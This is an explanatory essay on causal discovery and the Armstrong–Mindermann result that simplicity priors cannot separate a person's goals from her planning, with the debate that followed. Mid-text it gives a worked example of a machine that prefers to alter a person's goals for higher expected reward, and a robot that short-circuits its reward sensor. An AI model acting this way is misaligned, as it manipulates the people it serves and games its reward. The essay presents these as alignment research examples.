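Cold weather cools the room through the walls and warms it through the heater. The two effects cancel exactly, so outdoor temperature (X) and room temperature (Z) are independent. They become dependent given heater output (Y), because at any fixed output a warmer day means a warmer room. Every other pair of variables is dependent, whether or not we condition on the third. This is the pattern of a collider, and the graph X → Y ← Z satisfies the Markov condition with only two arrows.

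Raskutti and Uhler's method selects this graph because it has the fewest arrows. Of the six possible orderings of the variables, the two that put the heater (Y) last give two arrows, and the other four give three. The selected graph leaves out the arrow from weather to room and reverses the arrow from heater to room.

The true graph passes only the weakest razor, SGS-minimality. Removing any of its arrows would make it imply an independence that does not hold. Without X → Z, for example, it would imply that weather and room are independent given the heater's output. The true graph is not faithful, because it implies no independences and the data contain one. It fails Pearl's condition because the collider implies that independence, and it fails frugality because the collider has fewer arrows.

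The false graph might even seem reasonable, since many thermostats do respond to the temperature of the room. Fitting it to the data gives

Y = −2X + 0.3Z + noise

so the heater would run *harder* when the room is warmer. Someone who knows what heaters are for would find this suspicious. The razors cannot use that knowledge, because they consider only arrows and independences.

An experiment would expose the error quickly. If someone disconnects the sensor and sets the heater's output to a value y by hand, the room temperature becomes

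Z = 3y + 6X + e₂

Raising y by one unit then warms the room by three, whereas the false graph implies that setting the heater has no effect on the room. The weather also affects the room again, because the heater no longer compensates for it. The false graph implies that weather and room would remain independent whatever anyone did to the heater.

### Why regulators produce cancellations

Supporters of faithfulness have a standard reply to examples like this one. The cancellation needs a precise coincidence, and if nature picks the strength of each mechanism independently from a continuous range, the probability of an exact cancellation is zero. To see what the coincidence involves here, replace the heater's setting of 2 with an unspecified k:

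Y = −kX + e₁

Z = (6 − 3k)X + 3e₁ + e₂

Only k = 2 makes X drop out, and it also minimises the variance of the room temperature, (6 − 3k)² + 10. An engineer who wants the steadiest possible room will therefore choose the one setting that makes the true graph unfaithful. The argument from coincidence depends on nobody having chosen the setting for a purpose, which an observer of an agent should not assume.

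The engineer doesn't have to get the setting exactly right. With k = 1.9, the correlation between weather and room is about 0.09, and an investigator would need several hundred independent readings to distinguish it reliably from zero. Lam cites work by Caroline Uhler and others which found that such near-cancellations are common in finite data, even without an engineer. Lam also cites Holly Andersen's argument that systems can evolve towards exact cancellation when they settle into a long-term equilibrium.

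Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, makes the point for control systems in general. A control system holds a variable constant despite outside disturbances, so the variable shows almost no correlation with the disturbances that affect it. Variables with no direct causal connection can also be highly correlated. Kennaway also finds that these patterns persist when the system's parameters change. The heater above is more fragile, because better insulation would upset its cancellation until someone adjusted k. A heater that measured the room's temperature and corrected any error could keep it steady without being adjusted, but its graph would contain a loop, which the four razors exclude from the start.

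One solution is to assume more about the form of the mechanisms. If the noise terms are not normally distributed, the false graph fits less well, because the noise left over in its equation for Y is no longer independent of Z. LiNGAM, a method that Shohei Shimizu and others published in 2006, assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed, which lets it tell apart graphs that imply the same independences. This result depends on the additional assumptions, so an investigator would need some reason to believe them.

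### The direction with the shorter descriptions

Janzing and Schölkopf take a different approach to simplicity. Their rule uses Kolmogorov complexity and can choose between X → Y and Y → X, which the four razors treat as equivalent. It assumes that nature's mechanisms are independent of one another, so that knowing how a cause came about does not help anyone to describe how it produces its effect. A causal graph is acceptable only if the shortest description of the whole distribution is simply the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms placed one after another:

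K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = Σⱼ K(P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ))

This holds up to a constant that doesn't depend on the distribution. PAⱼ stands for the parents of Xⱼ. Janzing and Schölkopf credit Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx with an earlier statement of the rule.

In their main example, X is a switch with two equally likely positions, +1 and −1. Y follows a bell curve of width σ around μ + λ or μ − λ, depending on the switch's position. Describing X → Y requires three numbers, μ, λ and σ, which specify how Y depends on the switch. The switch itself requires none, because its two positions are equally likely.

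The opposite direction, Y → X, starts with the distribution of Y. This has two humps, and it takes all three numbers to describe them. The mechanism that sets the switch is then

P(X = 1 | y) = ½(1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²))

which requires μ again, along with λ/σ². If each number takes twenty bits, the descriptions come to 60 bits for X → Y and 100 bits for Y → X. Under the simplicity prior, that makes the odds in favour of X → Y about a trillion to one.

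The repetition of μ and λ/σ² is evidence against Y → X even for someone who hasn't considered the alternative. If Y caused X, the mechanism would be independent of Y's distribution, yet its curve would have exactly the position and slope needed to match the two humps. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that changing the curve's parameters independently of Y's distribution would generally produce a joint distribution that no longer consists of two bell curves.

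The assumption of independent mechanisms is essential. Janzing and Schölkopf also give an algorithmic version of the Markov condition, which replaces statistical independence with the absence of shared information and applies even to single objects, such as two suspiciously similar texts. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains why this condition cannot determine a direction by itself. Up to a constant,

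K(x) + K(y | x*) = K(y) + K(x | y*)

where x* is the shortest program for x. Describing x and then y takes as many bits as describing y and then x, so the algorithmic Markov condition identifies a graph only up to Markov equivalence. There may be physical reasons for the additional assumption. *On causally asymmetric versions of Occam's Razor and their relation to thermodynamics* (2007) works through simple physical models in which the description from cause to effect is the simpler one, because the laws of motion are simple and the systems involved start out statistically independent.

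Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) replaces it with a computable measure based on minimum description length, which scores a hypothesis by how far it compresses the data. Kolmogorov complexity can also be infinite for the distribution of something as simple as a coin toss, if the probability of heads is uncomputable. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore suggest describing probabilities only to a limited accuracy, at least as a starting point.

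The more fundamental difficulty is that the heater's mechanism isn't independent of the room's. Describing the true graph one mechanism at a time takes six numbers: the variance of X, the heater's setting and noise, and the room's two coefficients and noise. But the heater's setting of 2 is the ratio of the room's coefficients, 6 and 3, so five numbers are enough for the whole distribution. In a real house, where these figures might run to several decimal places, the redundant number would make the description considerably longer. The false collider takes only five numbers, none of which follows from the others, so counting parameters again favours the false graph. Janzing and Schölkopf report that Lemeire and Dirkx had already derived faithfulness from the rule, so the rule could hardly have selected the heater's true graph.

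Janzing and Schölkopf would look for an explanation of the shared information, and it exists because someone designed the heater to suit the house. Under their rule, investigators suspect a hidden cause or a loop when no graph passes, but here a false graph passes, so they get no warning. The assumption of independent mechanisms is false for any regulator that contains a model of its world in Ruffini's sense, meaning that the regulator and its world share information.

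### When the variables are hidden

All of these rules assume that the investigator has measured the relevant variables, but an observer of an agent's behaviour sees only the agent's inputs and outputs. In the early 1990s, Verma and Pearl showed that any graph with hidden, or latent, variables has a simpler counterpart that implies the same independences among the observed variables. In the simpler graph, each hidden variable has no causes and affects exactly two observed variables. An investigator who relies on these independences therefore cannot tell the two graphs apart, however elaborate the hidden part of the true graph is.

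The conclusions about observed variables become weaker too. In the garden, the collider valve → moisture ← rain no longer proves that rain wets the soil, because rain and moisture might share a hidden cause. The data show only that moisture does not cause rain. Some causal claims still hold even if there are hidden variables. If growth depends on moisture, and is independent of valve and rain given moisture, then moisture must affect growth. This inference still requires faithfulness, and it works only because the investigator has measured two unrelated influences on moisture.

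The observer has no such opportunity with the modules inside an agent, because it has measured none of them. If the policy is deterministic, the observations together determine every action, so the actions are trivially independent of one another given the observations. These independences therefore give no information about how the agent produces its actions. One heater might store an estimate of the outdoor temperature and a target for the room, and calculate its output from the two. Another might have a fixed circuit that multiplies the sensor's reading by −2. In both cases, the only arrow the observer can draw for the heater's own workings is X → Y.

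## The proof that simplicity does not separate goals from planning, 2017–2018

Few owners would care whether their heater stores a target temperature or has a fixed circuit, but the corresponding question about a person matters more. Suppose a tenant leaves her heater on every evening and turns it off every morning. She may like a warm bedroom, or she may prefer to sleep in the cold but be too tired in the evening to get up and switch it off. Anyone running the heater for her would need to know which, because it should stay on at night in the first case and go off in the second.

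The tags "goal" and "planning" describe the roles of the tenant's parts, which the observer must infer from her behaviour alone. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved that even complete knowledge of what a person does puts no limit on what the person might want, unless the observer assumes something about how the person plans. They also proved that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest possible explanation of the behaviour.

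### When the agent is known to plan well

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more in the long run. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed an optimal agent and worked out which reward functions would make its policy optimal. If the agent receives R(s) on arriving in state s, then R qualifies exactly when

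(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the agent's policy, P_a contains the corresponding probabilities for action a, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads to states with a higher average value.

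Many reward functions usually meet this condition. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the resulting ambiguity into two kinds. One kind, which they call *representational*, arises because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policies are optimal. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They also include constant reward functions in this kind. An agent that gets the same reward whatever it does has no reason to prefer any policy, so a constant reward function fits all behaviour and no experiment can exclude it.

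The other kind is *experimental* ambiguity, where two different sets of incentives produce the same behaviour in one environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on some of those routes. Researchers have often handled such cases by adding a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. A standard rule, which goes back to Ng and Russell, includes a penalty that favours rewarding few states. This penalty favours the explanation that the agent cares only about x, whether or not it also cares about y. Observing the agent in another maze works better. If the agent goes to y when x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the observer learns that it values y, and roughly how much.

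Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs surprisingly few experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state of the pair, which reveals which of the two it prefers. One experiment can test every pair at once, so repeated rounds soon find the best state and then the worst. Next, the agent chooses between each remaining state s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent shows where s lies between the worst and best states. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. Measuring a thousand states, each to within a thousandth of the full range, would take about thirty experiments.

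Amin and Singh call this experimenter unrealistic and also simulate one who can only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. One square is worth 10 points to the agent, five are worth 1 point each, and the rest nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged some square's value by more than 5 points on average, so they recommend choosing a series of mazes, each for how much it will reveal.

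### Adding an unknown planner

These methods assume that the agent acts optimally for its own reward function, but people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat how a person plans as a second unknown. They start with an environment that has states, actions, a starting state and a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, but no reward. For the tenant, the states are evening and morning, the actions are "on" and "off", and each state follows the other whatever she does.

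A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality along with every bias. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's policy π if

p(R) = π

The theory assumes complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour, so observing more of it could not help. To keep the proofs short, Armstrong and Mindermann consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, but they say the results also hold for agents that learn or remember.

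The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The definition of a planner doesn't require it to pursue the reward, so the tenant could have any reward function. The planner is slightly more constrained, because it must return π for at least one reward function.

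Suppose each of the tenant's four combinations of state and action has a reward of −1, 0 or 1, so that there are 81 possible reward functions. She has four possible policies, and a planner assigns one of them to each reward function. For any reward function, exactly a quarter of all possible planners produce her actual policy. An observer who began by thinking every planner equally likely, whatever her reward function, would therefore learn nothing about her goals from her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never establish what ought to be without a premise connecting the two.

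Inference can still work well when the observer considers only a few planners. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues inferred both the preferences and the planning flaws of simulated diners who walked around a grid of cafés, noodle shops and doughnut stores. Some diners failed to foresee the temptation of a nearby doughnut store and gave in, some foresaw it, and some did not know which places were open. The method chose among six planners, none of them anti-rational, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not find its success surprising. Even then, some of the results showed only that either the diner's choices were very noisy or the diner failed to foresee temptation.

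Armstrong and Mindermann stress in the conference version of their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), that observing an agent in more environments doesn't help. Consider an agent that always does what is worst by its own reward function. It would respond to each of Amin and Singh's gambles exactly as an optimal agent with the opposite rewards would. The experimenter would therefore infer the opposite of its true rewards, and testing the agent in new mazes would not reveal the mistake. Each new environment only shows more of the agent's policy, and the theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy.

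Other solutions to reward ambiguity also rely on a known planner. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch resolve the ambiguity for agents whose objective includes entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping their choices random. Such an agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, so how often it takes each action provides information that a strictly optimal agent's choices do not. But the observer has to know that the randomness comes from this bonus.

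### What acting on the wrong reward could cost

Suppose the landlord installs a controller that takes over the heater and tries to give the tenant what she wants. Write V_R(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns according to R, and V*_R for the most that any policy could earn. The regret of π is the shortfall:

Reg_R(π) = V*_R − V_R(π)

If every reward changes sign, so does the total, which means that V₋R(π) = −V_R(π). Adding the regrets of one policy under R and under −R therefore gives

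Reg_R(π) + Reg₋R(π) = V*_R + V*₋R

The policy π has dropped out of the right-hand side. Whatever the controller does, its regrets under R and −R have the same sum, so one of them must be at least half of that sum. The sum is also the largest regret that any policy can have under R, because the best policy for −R is the worst for R. Choosing the reward function for which the sum is greatest gives the bound:

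max_R Reg_R(π) ≥ ½ max_π′ max_R Reg_R(π′)

Any policy's worst case is therefore at least half as bad as the worst policy's. Watching the tenant does not improve this guarantee, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

In the heater example, the controller makes two choices a day, and each can earn between −1 and 1 point. Any fixed routine might be the exact opposite of what the tenant wants, in which case it falls short by 2 points at each choice, or 4 points a day, the maximum. A controller that tosses a coin for each choice falls short by at most 2 points a day on average. The best guarantee therefore comes from a controller that ignores the tenant. This concerns only the worst case. A controller that copies her routine may well serve her, but expecting this requires an assumption about people, such as that they rarely do the opposite of what they want.

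The bound follows an earlier theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They studied a robot that observes its reward through a channel that may distort it. In one of their examples, standing in the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor and produces the highest possible reading. The robot might conclude that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the cake reading could be the false one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then for any true reward function R and any distortion C, the reward 1 − R with the distortion C(1 − x) would produce the same readings. Every policy does badly under one of the two, so if all distortions are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum worst-case regret.

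In both proofs, reversing two hidden things leaves the visible result unchanged, and the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown distortion. A NeurIPS referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) therefore saw little novelty in this part of the paper and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to put more emphasis on the simplicity argument, which was new.

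A machine that acts on an uncertain reward might also have an incentive to change the person. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips it back. Even someone who knows the agent's complete algorithm can interpret its behaviour in several ways. If the agent wants to press the first button, flipping the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. If it wants to press the second, the switch frees it from a constraint. It may also want whatever it is doing at the time, in which case the switch changes its tastes.

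Now suppose a machine can alter a person so that she perfectly pursues a new goal of the machine's choice. It thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that her original reward function is the one that counts afterwards, and a 1 per cent chance that the new one does. If she is left alone, she earns 10 points by the original reward function. If the machine alters her, she earns 9.9 points by the original function or 100 by the new one, which the machine has chosen because it is easy to satisfy. The expected total is

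0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.9 ≈ 10.8

so the machine prefers to alter her, although it is almost certain that this makes her slightly worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if the person is not fully rational to begin with, the machine gains from overriding her even without changing her goal, because it can replace her policy with a better one for the reward function she already has.

### Three degenerate pairs

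Armstrong and Mindermann next look for what they call degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour but don't describe the person sensibly. The first combines a planner p_π, which returns π whatever reward function it receives, with a reward of zero for everything. Under this pair, the tenant wants nothing and simply has a routine.

The second pair uses a greedy planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to the action that the person actually takes and 0 to every other action. The tenant would then be perfectly rational, and her only goal would be to do what she does. For the third pair, define the negative of a planner by

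(−p)(R) = p(−R)

The negative of the greedy planner is an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Pairing it with −R_π means that the tenant hates everything she does and makes the worst possible choice every time. These are the three reward functions for her routine:

| State | Action | Does she take it? | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
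| Evening | On | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Evening | Off | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning | On | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Morning | Off | Yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The next table gives the policy that each planner returns for each reward function, with the evening action first. Her actual policy is "on, off".

| Planner | Given zero reward | Given R_π | Given −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (p_π) | On, off | On, off | On, off |
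| Greedy (p_g) | Tie | On, off | Off, on |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g) | Tie | Off, on | On, off |

The greedy planner returns her policy when given R_π, and the anti-greedy planner returns it when given −R_π. Where every action has the same reward, the output of either planner depends on how it breaks ties. The indifferent planner, which is the one used in the proof of the first theorem, returns her policy for any reward function.

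A controller that accepted one of these pairs would be no use to her. Zero reward would give it no basis for choosing between actions. With R_π it would copy her evening habit even if she leaves the heater on only because she is tired. With −R_π it would do the reverse of everything she does, turning the heater off in the evening and on in the morning.

### Why the simplest pairs include the degenerate ones

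Few people would take these pairs seriously as accounts of a tenant, but a simplicity prior does not rule them out, because any compatible pair already contains a description of the policy.

Take any compatible pair (p, R) and a program that describes it. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for π. The instruction has the same length whatever the pair is, so for some small constant a,

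K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Going from the policy back to a degenerate pair is just as cheap. To describe p_π, take the program for π and add an instruction to ignore the reward function. The zero reward takes almost nothing to describe, so for another small constant b,

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + b

Combining the two gives K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest, so the indifferent pair is within a + b bits of the minimum. If the tenant's full policy took a million bits to describe, every compatible pair would take about a million bits or more, and the indifferent pair would take only a few more bits than the policy itself.

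The same reasoning works for the greedy pair. A program for R_π runs π on the state and returns 1 if the result matches the given action, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner goes through the actions, keeps track of the best one so far and returns it at the end, which takes a short loop in most programming languages. The anti-greedy pair needs the same code with two minus signs added.

The size of the constants depends on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann build a condition on the language into the theorem. They consider four operations on pairs. Three of them turn a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs by way of its policy, and the fourth turns (p, R) into (−p, −R). A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these operations ever lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits:

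K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R) ≤ c for every pair (p, R) and each operation F

In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. Applying the first three operations to the simplest compatible pair produces the three degenerate pairs, and by the definition each is at most c bits longer.

The fourth operation gives the second result about simplicity. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is (−p, −R), because

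(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The operation adds at most c bits. Applying it again restores the original pair, so the step back also adds at most c bits, and therefore

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

This affects sensible pairs as much as degenerate ones. Suppose the right account of the tenant is that she likes warm nights and cool mornings and acts accordingly. An account on which she dislikes both and reliably does what is worst for her is about equally simple. If the right account is instead that she would rather sleep in the cold but is too tired to turn the switch, its negative is equally simple too.

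These proofs rely mainly on the definition of a c-reasonable language, so the significance of their result depends on how large c is. Armstrong and Mindermann say only that a reasonable language is one for which c seems intuitively low. A NeurIPS referee asked for an upper bound on the corresponding constant in the submitted version, pointing out that the number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with it. The request was fair, because if the extra code took thirty characters of ordinary text, c would be around 240 bits, and two pairs of "comparable" complexity could differ in prior probability by a factor of 2^240.

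A large constant could favour the right account of a person or the wrong one, depending on the language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is especially short, but they would have to know the right pair first. The right pair can be at most c bits shorter than any of the degenerate pairs, but the theorem sets no limit on how much longer it can be. If it is longer by many more than c bits, the prior strongly favours the degenerate pairs. The main point of dispute about the result became whether the right pair is that much longer.

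### Other ways to measure complexity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A measure that counted running time might penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to evaluate R_π for every available action and each evaluation runs the whole policy. For a person with a thousand possible actions, the planner would run the policy a thousand times to choose one action. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that speed might therefore identify the real planner, since a fully rational planner with every bias turned into a goal would probably be slow.

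In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalise running time. If l is the length of a program and t the time it takes to run the planner on the reward function, the measures are the smallest possible values of

l(planner) + l(reward) + log t

l(planner) + l(reward) + t

Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair. Its planner never uses the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy, and no compatible pair scores much lower on either measure than the lowest-scoring program for the policy. The first measure also penalises the greedy pair only slightly, since running the policy a thousand times instead of once adds about ten bits to log t.

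The second measure would penalise those thousand runs heavily, but the programs can be changed to avoid them if planners may read a reward function's source code as well as evaluate it. The program for R_π is written in a standard form, as a wrapper around the program for π. The greedy planner is changed to check first whether the reward program has this form. If it does, the planner takes out the program inside, runs it once and returns its action. Otherwise, it proceeds as before. The new planner returns the same actions as the old one for every reward function, but on R_π it takes only slightly longer than the policy. The wrapper and the extra check add little to the programs' length. The same change works for the anti-greedy pair.

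Neither measure excludes the wrapper, although it may seem like cheating for the planner to recognise the one case that would have exposed it. Excluding such programs would require an assumption about how real planners work, which goes beyond a preference for short and fast programs.

Another suggestion is to penalise only the complexity of the reward function, on the grounds that people's goals may be simple even if their planning is complicated. The indifferent pair then has the best possible score, because zero is the simplest reward function. Penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, which put all the detail into the reward function.

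An observer could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. All three degenerate pairs would fail, since each of them puts nearly everything on one side. Armstrong and Mindermann answer by combining two of them. Use some simple rule to divide the states into two groups, treat the person as indifferent in one group and greedy in the other, and move the boundary until the two sides balance. With only two states, the division for the tenant looks like this:

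| State | Planner | Reward for "on" | Reward for "off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | Returns "on" whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Morning | Takes the action with the higher reward | 0 | 1 |

This pair correctly returns "on, off" but is no more informative about her than the other three. It may not be the simplest balanced pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect a sensible account of a person to be simpler than this one. They add that most proposals of this kind they had heard came from a wish to escape the theorem, not from a principled view of how planners and rewards relate.

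Similar constructions may defeat other complexity measures, though Armstrong and Mindermann prove no general result. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's post in a series on learning human values, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation, the penalties used in machine learning to keep models simple. He still takes the proof as suggestive evidence that those penalties would not be enough to separate goals from planning either.

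## The dispute over the intended decomposition, 2018–2019

The theorem on simplicity shows that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour, but it does not show how simple the correct pair is. If the tenant leaves her heater on because she likes warm nights, the pair that says so might also be within a few bits of the minimum complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, and their Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, a reasonable pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior leads the observer away from the correct pair, which would otherwise remain among the leading candidates.

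They support the conjecture with mostly informal arguments, because a precise definition of a reasonable pair would probably solve the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute does not separate the conjecture from the theorem in its summary, which says the work showed that an AI that favours simpler hypotheses will come to favour incorrect models of a person.

The version they first submitted for publication did contain a formal result of this kind. It assumed that a description of the person's biases would be complex even for someone who already knew the policy. A NeurIPS referee objected that they had not justified this assumption and seemed to have chosen its exact size to make the proof work. The referee found their later explanation convincing, but they left the step as a conjecture in the revised paper.

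An equation shows what the conjecture requires. Write (ṗ, Ṙ) for the intended pair, the one that people would endorse, and π* for the shortest program that produces the policy π. Anyone who has the pair can produce π by applying ṗ to Ṙ. The rule that made the order of description irrelevant for cause and effect then gives, up to a constant,

K(ṗ, Ṙ) = K(π) + K(ṗ, Ṙ | π*)

The complexity of the simplest compatible pair is within a constant of K(π), so the last term measures how much more complex the intended pair is than the simplest one. Under Conjecture 9, therefore, someone who already has the shortest program for the tenant's behaviour would still need many more bits to specify what she wants and how she plans.

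### The case for a complex pair

The first argument for the conjecture rests on how detailed human biases are. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of *anchoring*. A reasonable pair has to imply not only that anchoring exists but also how strong it is for each person and product, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

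Armstrong and Mindermann measure this detail by the regret that the intended pair implies for the person's choices in every state. A real person's list of regrets would be long and irregular. The list is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the indifferent and greedy pairs imply no regret anywhere and the anti-greedy pair implies a loss of one point at every step.

This shows that the intended pair is complex, but the policy may be just as complex. An observer who knows the tenant's whole policy already knows what she would pay for chocolate after seeing any number. Her behaviour doesn't include the verdict that responding to the number is a mistake and paying more for better chocolate is not. The conjecture depends on how many bits such verdicts add.

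The second argument is that they add many, because they depend on who is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of Americans and Indians, who explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 work on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change how people assess their own values. A decomposition therefore contains information about the person who made it as well as the person it describes.

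Each independent yes-or-no judgement adds one bit, so thirty of them would multiply the odds against the intended pair by about a billion. But this holds only if π* carries no information about how to make the judgements. Disagreement also suggests that there are several reasonable pairs. The conjecture has to hold for the simplest of them, because an observer who would accept any reasonable pair doesn't need the bits that specify one judge's opinions.

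The third argument is that people have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one. Philosophers have proposed methods such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree, but these remain vague and disputed. Economists can infer preferences from choices if they assume that people choose rationally, but someone who fails to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative but not a proof. The record is weak evidence about K(ṗ, Ṙ | π*), because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy, let alone the shortest program for it. A short rule that starts from that program could exist even though nobody has been able to look for it.

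### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the theorem but argued that the conjecture did not follow. His "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis" was that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The theorem is compatible with this hypothesis. Every degenerate pair contains π, and the shortest way to write π might be to write out ṗ and Ṙ and apply ṗ to Ṙ. The degenerate pairs would then consist of the intended pair plus extra code, so a search that started with the shortest programs would reach the intended pair first.

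The tenant's two-state routine is too simple to show the appeal of this idea, because "on, off" is shorter than any description of a psychology. A complete human policy specifies a response to every situation a person could meet, so listing the responses would take an enormous amount of space. A compact account of what the person wants and how she thinks might be the best way to compress that list.

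Kokotajlo used the hypothesis to answer all three arguments. The intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, since the policy is complex too. The pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that generates the policy, because each is only one of many ways to do so. The shortest such program still has length K(π), by definition. As for past failures, physicists have not finished their work either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to the laws of nature. In the equation above, his hypothesis makes the last term small, because anyone who has π* can read the intended pair off it.

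### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also argued that the case against simplicity proves too much. Let E be everything that happens in the universe, C its initial conditions and L the laws that turn those conditions into events, so that

L(C) = E

Physics then also has degenerate pairs. One combines an empty void as the initial conditions with laws specifying that E happens, and another combines E itself as the initial conditions with laws that do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the simplest pair, and the three arguments for Conjecture 9 apply equally well to the true laws and to human preferences.

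The choice between these pairs affects the answers to questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Kokotajlo's example is whether posting the nuclear launch codes on the internet would have led to a launch. Under the first degenerate pair, the laws produce E whatever the initial conditions are, which implies that posting the codes would have been safe.

Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, including in circumstances that never arise, which corresponds to finding the policy π. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power could finish that task, but someone observing a person would still have to divide the policy into preferences and rationality after finding it. Kokotajlo answered that someone who knew every actual event would still need to separate laws from conditions to answer questions about other possible events.

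The two sides were comparing different objects. E is a single history, whereas π covers every situation the agent could face. An observer who knows π knows what the tenant would do on a night colder than any on record. The equivalent in physics would be knowing the histories that follow from every possible set of initial conditions, which would include knowing the laws. Another participant in the discussion noted a related difference: the laws operate at every moment, so a single history shows what they do to many different states, whereas a policy shows what the planner does with only one reward function.

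Physics also has degenerate pairs close to the minimum, so the existence of such a pair is not enough to discredit simplicity. One participant accepted the analogy but concluded that a literal search for the shortest compatible pair would probably fail to find usable laws of physics too.

### The bias function

Armstrong's main defence of the conjecture returned to the calculation of regret. Let b be the *bias function*, which gives the size of the person's error in every state. The intended pair determines both π and b, so up to a constant

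K(ṗ, Ṙ) ≥ K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*)

He compared this to two computer files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture and a second, detailed one. The second file must be larger if the second picture is at least partly independent of the first.

Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question. If the shortest program for the policy generates it from ṗ and Ṙ, then b is not independent of the policy, and K(b | π*) is small. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to construct b from the policy, but said the claim needed support. He argued that no elementary mathematical operation on the policy produces anything like b, and he counted the failure to find a simple method as evidence that none exists.

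He also estimated how many bits it would take to select the right program. If n programs generate the policy and are no longer than the shortest program that generates both π and b, selecting the right one takes log₂ n bits, so ten bits would be enough for a thousand programs. This quantifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows n for a human being. The argument about bias identifies the additional information in the intended pair, but it doesn't show that specifying this information takes many bits.

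Another participant suggested using people's statements about themselves, such as that they would exercise instead of watching television if they were more rational. Armstrong answered that a statement is one more piece of behaviour, and that treating it as evidence of a preference requires an assumption about when people tell the truth. The theorem already covers such statements if the policy includes everything the tenant would say, because the indifferent planner then returns her remarks about the heater along with her use of it.

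### A tie within a constant

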